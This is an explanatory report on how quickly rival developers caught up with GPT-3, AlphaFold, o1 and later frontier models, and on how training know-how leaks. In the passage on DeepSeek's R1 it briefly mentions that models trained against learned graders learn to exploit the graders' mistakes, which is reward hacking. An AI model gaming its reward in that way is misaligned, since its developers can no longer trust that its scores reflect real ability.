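GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights, and sold access through a service. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines how other developers caught up. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours on the study, mostly in 2022. He wrote case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

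Seven of the nine models counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning that they predicted text, used all their weights for every word, and took at least 10²³ operations to train (GPT-3 took about three times that). The stricter standard of replication required a model trained from scratch with GPT-3's architecture that scored within 2 per cent of GPT-3 on the same tests.

The study reports separate results for surpassing GPT-3 and replicating it, because a rival could build a better model without copying GPT-3. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. The first successful explicit replication was Meta's OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

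Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, largely followed the architecture and settings in GPT-3's paper but still had plenty of trouble training their model. They used 992 Nvidia A100 chips, and hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over two months. At times the model's error also rose sharply when it should have been falling, so they returned to an earlier saved copy and continued with smaller adjustments to the weights. They also tried a different training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

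A large open collaboration trained another model of about this size, BLOOM, on similar terms. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two chip failures a week and settings drawn partly from GPT-3's paper. The collaboration added 25 billion tokens of training because of new research, published during the run, on how much text large models need. A developer that follows slowly can use improvements that the original developer did not have.

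It can also buy better chips. Cottier made the following estimates, with 90 per cent confidence ranges in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12m ($5m to $33m) | $1.7m ($1.5m to $2.3m) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49m ($15m to $130m) | $6m ($4m to $10m) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's. Better chips account for most of the saving, since the A100 can be up to six times as efficient as the chip OpenAI had used. Free software for large training runs had also improved.

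For most of its 23-month lag, Meta was not trying to replicate GPT-3. During roughly the first 16 months, it was building other language models, including a conventional one with 13 billion weights. The replication project then took an estimated 78 days from its start to a finished model, and Meta published about four months later.

Across all the cases, Cottier ranks computing power as the biggest obstacle and engineering expertise as the second. He estimates that computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries in an average project, with a range of 3 to 81. Data was cheap by comparison, and developers had published most of the necessary ideas. Money and skill could partly replace each other. With about $10m for computing, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could probably have replicated GPT-3. With only $2m, a developer would have needed the staff and hardware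 of one of the top three to seven labs.

He also ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that sped followers up most, although it taught nobody how to train a model. Free or sponsored computing comes second, and open-source tools for large-scale training come third. Details of the method seem to have helped less. Knowing all of GPT-3's settings saved a follower an estimated 8 per cent of its computing costs. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers that Leahy had co-founded, by about two months.

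These are informed guesses. Nobody can check them against a case where the method was secret, because every developer in the study published its architecture and settings. GPT-3 was a closed model, but its method was fairly open, so it provides better evidence about money, skill and motive than about how long rivals need to find a method for themselves.

The motive to build such a model mattered most at the richest companies. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips to build something like GPT-3. According to Rethink Priorities, they had not realized how useful such models were, or how predictably they would improve with size. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, reports that most observers, including its writer, were also surprised that such a large increase in size did not bring diminishing returns.

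DeepMind's case is less clear. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, said that the company began scaling up its language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the work an organisational push.

Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have either built a model with GPT-3's capabilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it after about six months. (Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's error falls as its size, data and training compute grow.) His 90 per cent range is 1 to 18 months. This range is too wide to show whether the GPT-3 paper sped up rivals by a few weeks or by more than a year, but even 18 months is shorter than Meta's lag.

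The figure of 23 months depends on counting OPT-175B as a replication of GPT-3, and OPT-175B only just met the 2 per cent standard. Zhang and colleagues found that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks when neither model saw worked examples, but on average fell behind when both did. Cottier later wrote that if he were starting the project again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. Without it, the lag for a deliberate copy would be longer than 23 months.

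He gives two reasons why GPT-2 spread faster than GPT-3. GPT-3 took about a hundred times as much computing to train, and OpenAI did not release smaller versions of it. Cost also helps explain why a fairly small developer could build the image generator Stable Diffusion. By his rough calculation, it cost about 1/36 as much to train as the original GPT-3, because the chips were better and the training run was smaller.

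### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a better test of how rivals manage without a full description of the method. The program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In late 2020 it easily won CASP14, a contest in which such programs predict structures that are not yet public. DeepMind published the full method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, its own attempt at similar results.

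The academics had worked for about seven months from an outline of AlphaFold 2's design. According to Epoch AI, they knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from the aligned sequences of related proteins to a finished structure, and that it used attention, the transformer's mechanism for picking out the relevant parts of the input. They also knew that its structure-building part treated a rotated molecule as the same molecule. They did not know the exact architecture, the error measures DeepMind had trained it to reduce, or the training techniques.

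The RoseTTAFold team came close to matching AlphaFold 2 without knowing all the details of how it worked. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 for similarity to the true shape, compared with about 90 for AlphaFold 2. The team probably used only about half as much training compute, which may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI guesses that AlphaFold 2 also made better use of its compute, so the missing details probably explain some of the difference too.

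AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules, came out in May 2024 with a detailed description of the method but no code. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, that September, and a team at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November. These teams needed four to six months and reported results about as good as DeepMind's. They had a much fuller description than the RoseTTAFold team had, but they could also build on three years of public work on AlphaFold 2, so the description was not the only reason they succeeded so quickly.

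### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI revealed even less about o1, its first reasoning model, when it released a preview in September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to think at length before answering, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or how it rewarded answers, and users saw only a summary of the model's chain of thought.

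Many outsiders guessed that the method was elaborate. One popular candidate was a process reward model, a second network that grades each reasoning step. Another was Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to explore many possible continuations before choosing a move. DeepSeek tried both while developing R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or tell whether it is correct, and a model trained against such a grader learns to exploit the grader's mistakes. Tree search needed a network that could judge how promising a half-finished answer was, and DeepSeek found this network too hard to train.

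DeepSeek's experience shows that a developer could do without either technique, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI did. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method with far fewer parts. The researchers started with their own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer. Simple programs checked whether the answer was right and whether the output had the required format. Nobody graded the reasoning or showed the model how a person would reason.

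The training algorithm was GRPO, the same one that the ByteDance and Tsinghua team later adjusted, which reinforces the above-average answers in each group. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the size of the push for or against an answer depended on its reward *r*:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the others earn nothing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training reinforces right answers to hard problems most strongly, because few other answers in the group are right.

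After 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 problems in each, the model's score on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers had grown much longer, and it had started to check its own work and try other approaches. But the answers of this model, which DeepSeek called R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so the company added several stages for R1. It first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. Next came training on about 800,000 selected answers and other examples, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added the rewards for general helpfulness only once the model's reasoning was well established, because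 they came from neural networks, which a model can exploit.

The method was simple but still easy to miss. DeepSeek compared GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with one setting at its usual default, but almost caught up after careful tuning. A team that tried the right idea with the default setting could easily have concluded that the idea was wrong, as in the last row of the search table.

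DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after the o1 preview. On the 2025 AIME, R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for the December version of o1. DeepSeek was able to move this quickly partly because it already had a strong base model and needed only to do the post-training, which is much shorter. Whether that base model had learned from OpenAI's outputs is disputed. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, including the base model. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, but it calls that figure a speculative guess.

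R1's report then shortened the search for everyone else. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team had a working version within two months, after fixes that included raising the cap on each update to 1.28 times. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* later showed that the company had set the cap at 11 times for R1's first round of reinforcement learning. It warned that a lower cap can make the training ignore many of the words. DeepSeek had therefore run into the same problem as the ByteDance and Tsinghua team, and had set a much higher cap to deal with it. The team was right to suspect that the original report had left out something important.

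Several Chinese developers followed DeepSeek's example and released their models' weights, and Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models.

### Comparing the lags

| First system | What rivals had to go on | Follower | Lag | How close it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Paper, model code, smaller versions | Brown students' model, August 2019 | 6 months | Slightly worse |
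| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper with settings, paid service | Gopher, finished December 2020 | 7 months | Better |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper with settings, paid service | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | About 2 per cent worse on average |
| AlphaFold 2, late 2020 | Outline of the design | RoseTTAFold, July 2021 | 7 months | 80 against 90 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Detailed paper without code | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Comparable |
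| o1, September 2024 | Brief description, summaries of its reasoning | R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Close in mathematics |
| R1, January 2025 | Weights and report | ByteDance and Tsinghua team, March 2025 | 2 months | Better than DeepSeek's result with the same base model |

Some of the companies that caught up fastest had a head start. DeepSeek had published GRPO early in 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, and one of its researchers had already introduced simple rule-based rewards for mathematics problems. DeepMind was scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared. Counting from the release makes it look as though these companies learned the whole method in four or seven months, when they had been working on parts of it for longer. Their earlier work supports the view that much of the know-how was already in the field. They may still have learned something from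 the releases, since o1 may have helped DeepSeek decide which of its existing projects to back.

The first developer also has a head start that outsiders can't see. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine months. Gopher was finished seven months after GPT-3 became public, which is the relevant figure for how quickly a rival can respond to a release. But that was at least eleven months after OpenAI had GPT-3 in the laboratory, which is closer to OpenAI's actual lead. Outsiders first read about Gopher in December 2021, so the lag was 19 months for anyone who relied on public announcements.

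The same uncertainty affects the most extreme claim about o1, a rumour reported by Epoch AI that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If it is true, the public lag of several months was mostly spent on training, testing and preparing for release. But OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

The followers also met very different standards. RoseTTAFold would fail Cottier's 2 per cent limit by a wide margin. R1 would fail it on the 2025 AIME, where it scored nearly 5 percentage points below o1, although it did slightly better than o1 on another American mathematics competition. The limit also doesn't cover abilities outside the chosen tests, where OPT-175B seems to have fallen short.

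Finally, the table includes only followers that succeeded in matching the earlier system. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and by 2022 had trained a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier counted this as an unsuccessful attempt, so there is no lag to report for EleutherAI.

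## How far behind are the followers now?

The histories of GPT-3, AlphaFold and o1 each show how long a follower took to match one system. To measure whether followers in general are keeping up, we need a scale that covers all models, including those that weren't given the same tests. Epoch AI publishes one, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight models released between November 2025 and July 2026 were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The lag appears longer on tests whose questions developers can't see, and close to zero on a few popular tests.

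### Turning test scores into months

AI companies report how their models do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. A benchmark is useful only for a while, because models that get nearly everything right all look alike. Epoch therefore estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the capability of each model. The method comes from item response theory, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A model's expected score on a benchmark is

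score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is its slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 per cent.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 158 should score 69 per cent. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 110, the two models would score 98 and 99 per cent, which hardly separates them. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known results as closely as possible. It fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

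A point means nothing outside the index, so Epoch AI also measures the gap in time, by finding when the best closed model had the score the follower has now. The rate of progress gives a rough conversion from points to time. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points is about seven months.

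Yet when Epoch AI reported a gap of 8 points in May 2026, its headline estimate of the lag was four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch treats near ties. It recalculates the scores many times from resampled data, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

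### Epoch's estimates since 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been about 3 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The May 2026 figure of 4 months covers January to May of that year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a slight widening, but 4 months is well within the earlier range, and the two studies averaged the gap in different ways.

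Chinese models look further behind. Epoch AI found that they lagged American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so it is odd that their average lag is twice the open-weight figure. One reason is that this study had a stricter rule for ties, counting two models as equal only if they were within a point of each other. Another is that Meta's Llama models, which are open but not Chinese, kept the average open-weight lag down in the early years. Llama 3.1 was briefly level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024.

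A simpler calculation avoids the argument about ties. For each open model, it finds the last record-setting closed model that the open model beat and the first one that beat it. The lag is the time from some point between those two models' releases to the open model's own release. The table applies this method to Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026, before the autumn's new models. Each open model in the table was the highest-scoring open model when it came out.

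| Open-weight model | Score | Last closed record it beat | First closed model to beat it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 129.0 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 1–2 |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 1–4 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 3–4 |
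| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, June 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6–8 |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 150.9 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5–6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7–8 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4–5 |

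The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, or about two months of progress at the current rate. The lag also moves in jumps. On 15 July 2026, the best open model was still GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and closed models had passed its level eight months earlier. The next day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which roughly halved the lag.

Some rich American companies were no closer to the frontier than the Chinese ones. In July 2026, xAI released Grok 4.5 and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Both are closed models, and both scored about 154, which the leaders had passed seven months earlier. Kimi K3 beat them a week later. The lag between the leaders is only weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro after 47 days. So the open-weight lag is partly the gap between two or three companies and everybody else.

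### Public and private tests

Another approach is to take one benchmark at a time and measure the time between a closed model first passing some score, such as 60 per cent, and an open model first passing it. In spring 2026, about 110 such measurements on 17 benchmarks gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests, or do not fully remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch gives the same reason in its May study for thinking its own figure is too low. But the figure from private tests may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers usually run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. Some of the private tests have also leaked a little to the developers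 of closed models, which would make those developers seem to have reached a given level sooner than they did.

The US government's evaluations avoid the hosting problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's results on two public tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

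In CAISI's programming results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6. Familiarity with the public test probably explains some of the difference, but the tasks also differ. PortBench tasks involve rewriting a whole program in another programming language, while SWE-bench Verified tasks involve a single repair.

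In May 2026, CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a longer lag of eight months, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch's scores give almost the same lag, since V4 Pro falls just short of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. But Kimi K2.6, an open model released four days before V4 Pro, scored less than two points higher, which was enough to cut the lag to between five and six months. Such a small difference in score could shift the estimated lag by about three months because the frontier had hardly moved between August and November 2025.

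V4 Pro did better on cost than on capability. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in both cost and performance. Eight months later, V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. The lag measures only capability, so a follower that is behind by that measure can still be more efficient.

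### Kimi K3 and the choice of skills

Kimi K3 was nearly level with the frontier on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but further behind in mathematics. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those three models had been out for seven weeks. scaling01 points out that 24 of the benchmarks tested either vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks done with software tools), and that none tested cyber skills, biology or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

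The gap shown by an overall index also depends on how the index weights its tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of the weight in its index to agent tasks and short programming problems. scaling01 calculates that K3 was about a month and a half behind by that index. By Epoch's index, it was four or five months behind. Someone who wants a cheap programming assistant has reason to prefer the first figure, while the second is a better guide to whether Moonshot can build a generally capable model.

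Cyber skills are the specialty that has been measured best, because governments worry about them most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached its figure of four to seven months by giving models two kinds of test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code, on which GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. The other tests were simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has run fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence, but like PortBench, they suggest that followers are further behind on long tasks than on short ones.

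Other estimates are similar. Security researchers at Lyptus put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* on 16 October 2026, was 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, then the best open model in this field, based on a cyber version of Epoch's index. An earlier version of that index, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

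On one well-known test, though, GLM-5.3 did not lag. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known security flaws. GLM-5.3 was behind both American models on a test of exploiting such flaws, so the CyberGym score alone does not show that China has caught up.

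Open models may be at least as far behind on tasks outside computing. In September 2026, Epoch tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, and open models were again about seven months behind. Developers are unlikely to have tuned a model for that task.

### The best model or the first one?

Some disagreements about the lag come from comparing a follower with different closed models. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored almost exactly the same. But Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that level in November 2025, which makes the lag seven months. The earlier date is the right one to use when asking when someone first knew how to build such a model.

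Nobody can yet measure how long followers will take to reach the best model available now. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch, with a range of roughly nine to fourteen months. This is much longer than K3's lag of four or five months because, in the projection, American models improve faster than Chinese ones. The projection extends a straight-line trend and relies on a converted score for Mythos Preview, which Epoch had not rated.

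Mythos Preview also shows that public release dates can understate the lead. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, but its employees had been able to use a version since 24 February. Six weeks is a large addition to a lag of four or five months. Followers have private versions too, so the two delays partly cancel out, but scaling01 thinks American companies' much more thorough safety testing could add another month to their real lead.

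### Has the lag been stable?

The lag has been fairly stable since late 2025, but it varied more before then. It was about 14 months in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 drew close to GPT-4, then 1–4 months for about a year, and then 4–8 months. Comparisons on individual benchmarks also show the gap at its smallest around the release of R1 and growing afterwards. By contrast, AISI found that the lag in cyber skills shrank from 6–10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025 to 4–7 months for those released in 2026. Every figure is uncertain by a couple of months, so none of the recent changes is strong evidence of a trend.

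Even a rough stability is informative, because the leaders were moving quickly and publishing less about their methods. If followers improve at a rate *g* while the frontier improves at a rate *r*, the lag changes by

1 − *g*/*r*

years each year. Followers who progressed half as fast as the leaders would fall behind by another six months every year. Nothing like that has happened. Between July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out, and July 2026, when K3 did, the best open score rose by 28 points and the best closed score by about 32. The followers therefore moved at almost nine tenths of the leaders' pace, and the lag should have grown by about a month and a half a year, which is roughly what the table shows.

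This is strong evidence against the fear that a few companies could keep the knowledge to themselves, at least for advances of the kind made so far. It also suggests that the knowledge doesn't spread immediately, because most of the recent lags are longer than the roughly three months a training run takes. Followers could be spending the remaining months searching for the method or waiting for chips.

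Gradual spread of knowledge would produce a steady lag, but so would other things. Two companies that learned nothing from each other would stay half a year apart if one had started half a year later and both improved at the same rate. Distillation could keep the lag steady, since followers could train on the outputs of each new closed model. A follower that already knew how to build the leading models could also stay behind if it were permanently short of computing power.

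A better test is whether followers reproduce sudden advances that they had shown no sign of making on their own. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen. AISI warned that the short lags it had measured for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't show that open models would repeat these jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. If open models make the same jump within about a year, that will be good evidence that they can follow sudden advances as well as gradual ones.

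The lag still won't show how the followers built their models. Open-weight models include gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If that had been the best open model, the lag would have measured how much OpenAI chose to give away, and nobody would have learned anything new about building models. Chinese companies can also reach the same score in quite different ways. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's results. For GLM-5.3, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) prefers the simplest explanation, which is that Z.ai is very good at its job. Z.ai's GLM models go back to March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the company had been building up some of the know-how behind GLM-5.3 for five years, even though the model seemed to arrive months after its American rivals.

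## How does the method leak, and can its owners stop it?

Z.ai learned some of what it knows through five years of practice, but know-how also moves between developers. They read each other's papers, inspect each other's open models, hire each other's staff, talk to each other, share suppliers and occasionally steal. The knowledge they gain depends on the route. A paper provides ideas and settings, a model file reveals a design, and a stolen folder may contain code, but skill nearly always moves with the people who have it.

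### Papers and open weights

A single paper can make training cheaper for everyone who reads it. In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which implied that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. Rethink Priorities estimates that a developer who followed these laws could match GPT-3 for about a third of the computing cost. The findings also led the BLOOM collaboration to lengthen its training run.

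Smaller published details save other developers less time. EleutherAI took the settings for its 2022 model, which has 20 billion weights, from GPT-3's paper instead of searching for its own. Cottier thinks this saved about a month, with a range from nothing to three months. He also thinks EleutherAI lost about four weeks because there was no large enough public collection of text, or public code for preparing one.

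He calls the cumulative effect a diffusion cascade. Datasets, smaller models, software tools and descriptions of methods each make the next large model easier to build, even if the leading model stays closed. Keeping its methods secret therefore protects a company less while its competitors keep publishing.

Releasing a model's weights reveals an architecture that is known to work. When Moonshot borrowed DeepSeek-V3's architecture for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, its engineers could be confident that the design would work at that size. They still needed their own data and training run, and DeepSeek's weights were little help with either.

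### Job moves and conversation

A researcher who joins a competitor brings the judgement that papers leave out, and can usually do so legally. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

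xAI then rewrote its complaint around a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, xAI said OpenAI had wanted secrets related to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June 2026, and did not let xAI amend it again. She considered such questions a routine part of hiring, and warned that a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

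Nobody has established what OpenAI learned from Li or the others, if anything. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that if the case had continued, xAI would also have had difficulty proving that OpenAI had used a stolen secret. Mansfield's manufacturers had the same difficulty with processes they sent abroad.

Conversation is the hardest route to document because most shop talk, unlike Li's presentation, leaves no record. But Collins found that one conversation could have saved a laser laboratory about six months. Security specialists consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

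### Suppliers and theft

AI developers also rely on cloud companies, chip makers, data-labelling firms and free-software developers. What a supplier could pass on depends on its job. A labelling firm sees training examples, while a chip designer learns which calculations its customer wants to speed up. A supplier can also let in a thief by accident, as happened in 2013, when criminals broke into the American retailer Target's network through a heating and ventilation contractor and exposed the data of about 110 million customers.

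The best-documented theft from an AI developer involved information about the hardware and software used to train models. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. They covered Google's AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

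A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence for that insufficient and threw out all seven (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), but he let the theft convictions stand. In his ruling, he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned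 over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case is better evidence that documents can leak than that know-how can. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury he had never used the files, transferred them or tried to sell them. If the lawyer was right, Ding took Google's secrets but nobody benefited from them.

### What makes an idea hard to keep

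Court cases cover only the leaks that somebody noticed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, instead asked specialists what a thief could do. Ten took part in a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed in writing. They judged which methods were feasible for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defences would work. The RAND team compared these two sets of judgements to see where the defences were too weak or stronger than necessary, and followed up with interviews.

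The resulting catalogue has 44 attack vectors, meaning ways to obtain a secret without permission. RAND had already listed 38 of them in a 2024 report on protecting weights. Most of the six additions involve former employees, conversation, or someone watching or listening, which work well for stealing an idea but not an enormous file. The specialists worried most about leaks through people, including staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference. They thought even an amateur could use several of the 44, because these depend more on the owner's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

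These are judgements about what could happen, and they give little evidence of how often it does. RAND also lists only one panel participant with expertise in AI research, compared with four in security engineering and three in human intelligence. The panel was probably better at judging how a secret might escape than which secrets a rival would find useful.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily an algorithmic insight leaks:

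- **Size.** A person can remember a short trick, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** An idea that many engineers need for their work has many possible leakers.
- **Medium.** An insight may be in code, documents, slides or somebody's head, and often in all of them at once.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how the product behaves.

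Transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want the insight. A technique that works on many kinds of model is worth more than one that suits a single design, and any technique is worth less if others will soon find it or something better.

The higher cap on updates that DeepSeek used for R1 shows how these properties combine. It was a single number, so anyone who had seen it could repeat it. Users could not detect it from R1's answers. It was useful to other teams training with the same algorithm, but the ByteDance and Tsinghua team found its own version within about two months. Google's supercomputer software was much harder to pass on. Ding took about a year to copy his documents, and a rival would still have needed engineers who could understand them.

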